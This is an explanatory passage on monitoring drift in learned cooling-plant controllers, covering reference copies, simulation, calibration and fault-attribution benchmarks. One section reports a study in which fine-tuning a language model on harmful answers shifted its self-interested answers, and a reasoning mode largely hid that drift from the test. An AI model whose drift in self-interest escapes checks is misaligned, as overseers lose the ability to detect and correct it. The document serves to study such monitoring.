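A frozen reference is a saved copy of the controller, including its input scaling and any output limiter. Staff can feed it the states logged last week and compare its commands with those the current controller issued. Unlike the drift distance D, which uses a fixed set of states, this comparison covers conditions that have become common since the controller was installed.

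Even if neither policy changes, the average difference between them can change on recent states while staying the same on a fixed set. If the policies differ by 4 points at peak load and agree otherwise, their average difference over a month's log is 0.4 points when peak load makes up 10% of the log and 1.6 points when it makes up 40%. Staff therefore need the fixed states to measure drift and the recent ones to judge how much it matters now.

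Using the same inputs for both controllers can cancel sensor error when their outputs are compared. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that long-term instrument drift should cancel when a measurement compares two objects on the same instrument. Similarly, a temperature sensor that reads half a degree high gives both controllers the same wrong input. The error cancels only in part, however, if one controller responds to temperature more strongly than the other.

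### Why similar commands are not enough

Suppose the plant has a chilled-water storage tank, and each percentage point of pump speed adds 0.5% of the tank's capacity per hour. A comparison of commands shows that the current controller commands 1 point less than the original in every logged state, but the effect on the tank depends on how the controllers respond to its level. If neither responds, the level falls further below what it would be under the original controller by 12% of capacity a day. If both raise the pump speed by 0.2 points for every 1% that the level falls, the gap settles at 5%.

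A large difference can also be harmless. If a controller fills the tank an hour later than the original, its actions would differ greatly from the original's during two hours of the night, but the tank might be just as full by morning.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitation policy's errors can compound, so that its performance loss can grow with the square of the length of a run. A policy that errs in 0.1% of the states its teacher visits would average 0.1 errors in 100 steps if it stayed among those states. In the worst case, their bound allows a performance loss equal to 10 bad steps.

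Engineers also need to run the controllers in closed-loop simulation. They start both controllers in the same state, with the same weather and cooling demand, and let each controller's commands determine what happens next. They can then compare temperatures, energy use and control effort over days or weeks.

The reliability of these runs depends on the plant model. *Physical AI* recommends varying the physical property that a diagnosis points to, such as friction if objects slip, because varying unrelated properties does not test the correction. It also warns that a simulator can rank policies usefully without establishing that the best one is reliable enough. During physical trials in a fleet of robots, some machines can keep running the previous release so that the two releases can be compared over the same period. A single cooling plant can't run both controllers at once, and alternating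 them from day to day would work less well because heat stored in the building carries over.

### Separating a changed plant from a changed controller

If engineers keep a frozen controller and a model of the plant as it was at installation, they can test both the frozen and current controllers on both the original and current plants. In this invented example, all four runs use the same year of weather and demand and keep the rooms equally comfortable. The results are energy index values, where lower is better.

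| | Original plant | Current plant |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 100 | 104 |
| Current controller | 108 | 105 |

The controller's change raises the index by 8 on the original plant but by only 1 on the current plant, perhaps because training has partly compensated for wear. The plant's ageing raises the index by 4 with the original controller, so the two changes together raise it from 100 to 105. An operator who knew only the total rise might well attribute it to the ageing plant.

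The difference matters when staff repair the plant. If they restored the plant to its original condition but kept the current controller, the index would rise from 105 to 108. Their energy bill would go up, and they might conclude that the repair had failed. Restoring the original controller as well would bring the index back to 100.

There is no single correct way to divide the total rise of 5 between plant and controller. If the plant changes first, the plant accounts for 4 and the controller for 1. If the controller changes first, the controller accounts for 8 and the plant for −3. Averaging the two orders gives the controller 4.5 and the plant 0.5, but all four figures are more useful than any such split.

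The test depends heavily on the plant models. Engineers can check the figure of 105 against the energy meter, and 100 against old records if they adjust for weather. They could check 104 by running the original controller on the real plant for a while. They can't check 108 against real measurements because the original plant no longer exists.

Model errors also affect the comparison unevenly. If each result had an independent standard error of 2, the difference between two results would have a standard error of about 2.8. The controller's effect of 8 on the original plant would be fairly clear, but its effect of 1 on the current plant would be indistinguishable from zero. An error that affects both controllers equally on the same model cancels out of the difference. However, engineers usually fit the original plant's model to data from the original controller, and the current plant's model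 to data from the current one. Each model is therefore less reliable for the other controller, whose commands may lie outside the data. As a result, the figures of 108 and 104, which make the test informative, are the least reliable.

### Calibrating the test with known drift

A comparison that finds no drift is useful only if staff know how much drift it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) addresses this problem for language models' dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or declining chances to gain more resources.

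The main test of self-interest has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and a separate language model classifies the answers. Every version of a model answered every question twice to measure the noise floor. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To measure sensitivity, Kaplan induced drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan also trained a comparison model on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself. One of the two models tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions.

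| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model passed at 75% on a test that could detect a drift of about 3 points in four out of five attempts. But the same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. A PID loop could similarly hide drift in a learned controller, because the loop corrects the controller's commands. Engineers should therefore test the controller in simulation with and without that correction.

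The stated sensitivity is somewhat optimistic. Readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Kaplan's bounds on undetected drift omit this variation, even though the comparisons with reasoning on used different instances. Kaplan also calculated the sensitivity figures after the experiments, and most doses were tested with a single training run.

The method could carry over to controllers with some changes. A controller with fixed weights usually gives the same command twice for the same input, so repeating the test would give a noise floor of zero. Engineers would instead have to train two copies on the same data from different random starting points, or run one controller through different samples of weather. If n paired runs give differences with a standard deviation of s, then the smallest drift that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80%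 of the time is about

2.8 · s / √n

With a standard deviation of 2 points and 25 simulated weeks, that is 1.1 points. Halving it would take 100 weeks.

Controllers also allow more direct calibration. Nobody knows in advance how much a given share of harmful answers in the training data will change behaviour, but engineers can add exactly 0.2 points a week to a pump controller's command in a simulation. They should then run the usual maintenance on the drifting controller, because the monitor has to work despite it. In the chilled-water example, engineers would learn from this test, before the controller went into service, that resetting the baseline and the sum every four weeks leaves the CUSUM with only about a 12% chance of raising an alarm in a year.

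A calibration based on induced drift applies only to the kinds of drift that engineers thought to induce. For example, a monitor that detects a steady rise in every command may still miss a change that occurs only on humid days.

### Can software identify the cause?

Attributing a fault from operating logs alone is harder than running controlled comparisons. Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for log-based attribution in *TRACE*, using ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks. They inserted one fault into each of 1,918 recorded runs. Some faults moved an object, some made the agent misidentify one, and others changed the agent's decisions, imposed a new rule or handed control to a person. A model then had to identify which of five layers the fault affected (state, observation, decision, rules or control) and which of ten mechanisms caused it.

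Macro-F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false positives and give every category equal weight, were near 0.70 for the layer and 0.49 for the cause, compared with about 0.20 and 0.10 for guessing. Simple logistic regression did about as well as a transformer network. The errors in identifying the layer were mostly confusions between the state of the world and the agent's observation of it. In a cooling plant, this would mean mixing up water that is too warm and a thermometer that reads too high.

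The benchmark does not test slow drift. Its "policy drift" faults overwrite ten steps of a run with a repeated loop, wrong actions or excessive turning. These faults are conspicuous and brief, and no update occurs that could hide them. Zuniga and colleagues acknowledge that their faults are "cleaner than the mixed, gradual deviations of practice", and they have not tested whether the results transfer to industrial control. A benchmark for controller drift would need small changes spread over many runs, with recalibrations in between.

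In their study, one log field recorded changes made by the fault-inserting software. A model found the fault's exact starting step in 98% of runs with that field, but in only 22% without it. Engineers who calibrate a monitor with artificial drift should check that they haven't left a similar clue in the data.

### The cost of keeping a reference

Engineers can run most of these checks on copies, without disturbing the plant. Tests on the real plant are more disruptive. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes the usual as-found checks of nuclear instruments as intrusive, and according to *A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration*, over 90% of sensors turn out to be within specification. Running the original controller on a live plant, or adding small test signals to its commands, uses extra energy or reduces comfort, and will also often reveal no drift.

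Nuclear plants can reduce manual checks by comparing each sensor's reading with an estimate based on other readings. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* notes that the estimate may come from a physical model or a neural network. The check then depends on the model's accuracy and on not retraining it with drifted readings. For a controller, a reasonable compromise would be to replay stored states at every update, run closed-loop simulations before each release, and reserve live trials for when the simulations disagree with the plant's records.

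A frozen reference also becomes outdated when the plant changes for good reasons. If staff install a larger pump that moves as much water at 40% speed as the old one did at 55%, the original controller will still command 55%, and the comparison will show a difference of 15 percentage points even if the current controller is right. Recording commands as water flow instead of pump speed would avoid this problem, but not one caused by a new chiller or a different use of the building. The old reference still measures how much the controller has changed, but it no longer shows which command is better.

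Grand Gulf's rules for replaced instruments suggest a way to renew the drift record. When staff replace an instrument with a different model, Entergy has them keep the old record under a changed name and start a new one. After a repair, they leave out the as-found reading because it reflects a fault, not ordinary drift. That makes sense for estimating normal drift, but it removes some of the worst readings from the statistics. Keeping and marking such readings would be safer for a controller.

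Engineers should also run the old and new references on the same states before they switch. In each state, if π₀ is the original policy, π_r the new reference and π_k a later version, then

π_k − π₀ = (π_k − π_r) + (π_r − π₀)

so the record of total drift continues across the change. This works for signed differences in individual states but not for D, which averages absolute values. A rise of 2 points followed by a fall of 2 would add up to 4, although the command had returned to where it began. If a new sensor changes what the inputs mean, the old and new records may not connect at all, and staff should note the gap.

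Someone has to decide when a change in the plant justifies a new reference. Renewing the reference after every alarm would mask drift again, while never renewing it would produce alarms that staff learn to ignore. A documented change to the plant is a better reason to renew it than an alarm alone. Gradual fouling gives no obvious date for renewal, but the four-way comparison can help by showing whether the original controller still performs well on the current plant. Keeping the first approved version alongside later ones also guards against bio-creep without giving up later improvements.

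It helps if the person who reviews drift is not the one who carries out the updates. At Grand Gulf, the maintenance department calibrates the instruments, system engineers enter and screen the readings, and design engineers review the drift. For instruments calibrated during refuelling, that review should be finished within nine months of the end of the outage. A controller that updates every night would need a much shorter deadline, because it could change about 270 times in nine months.
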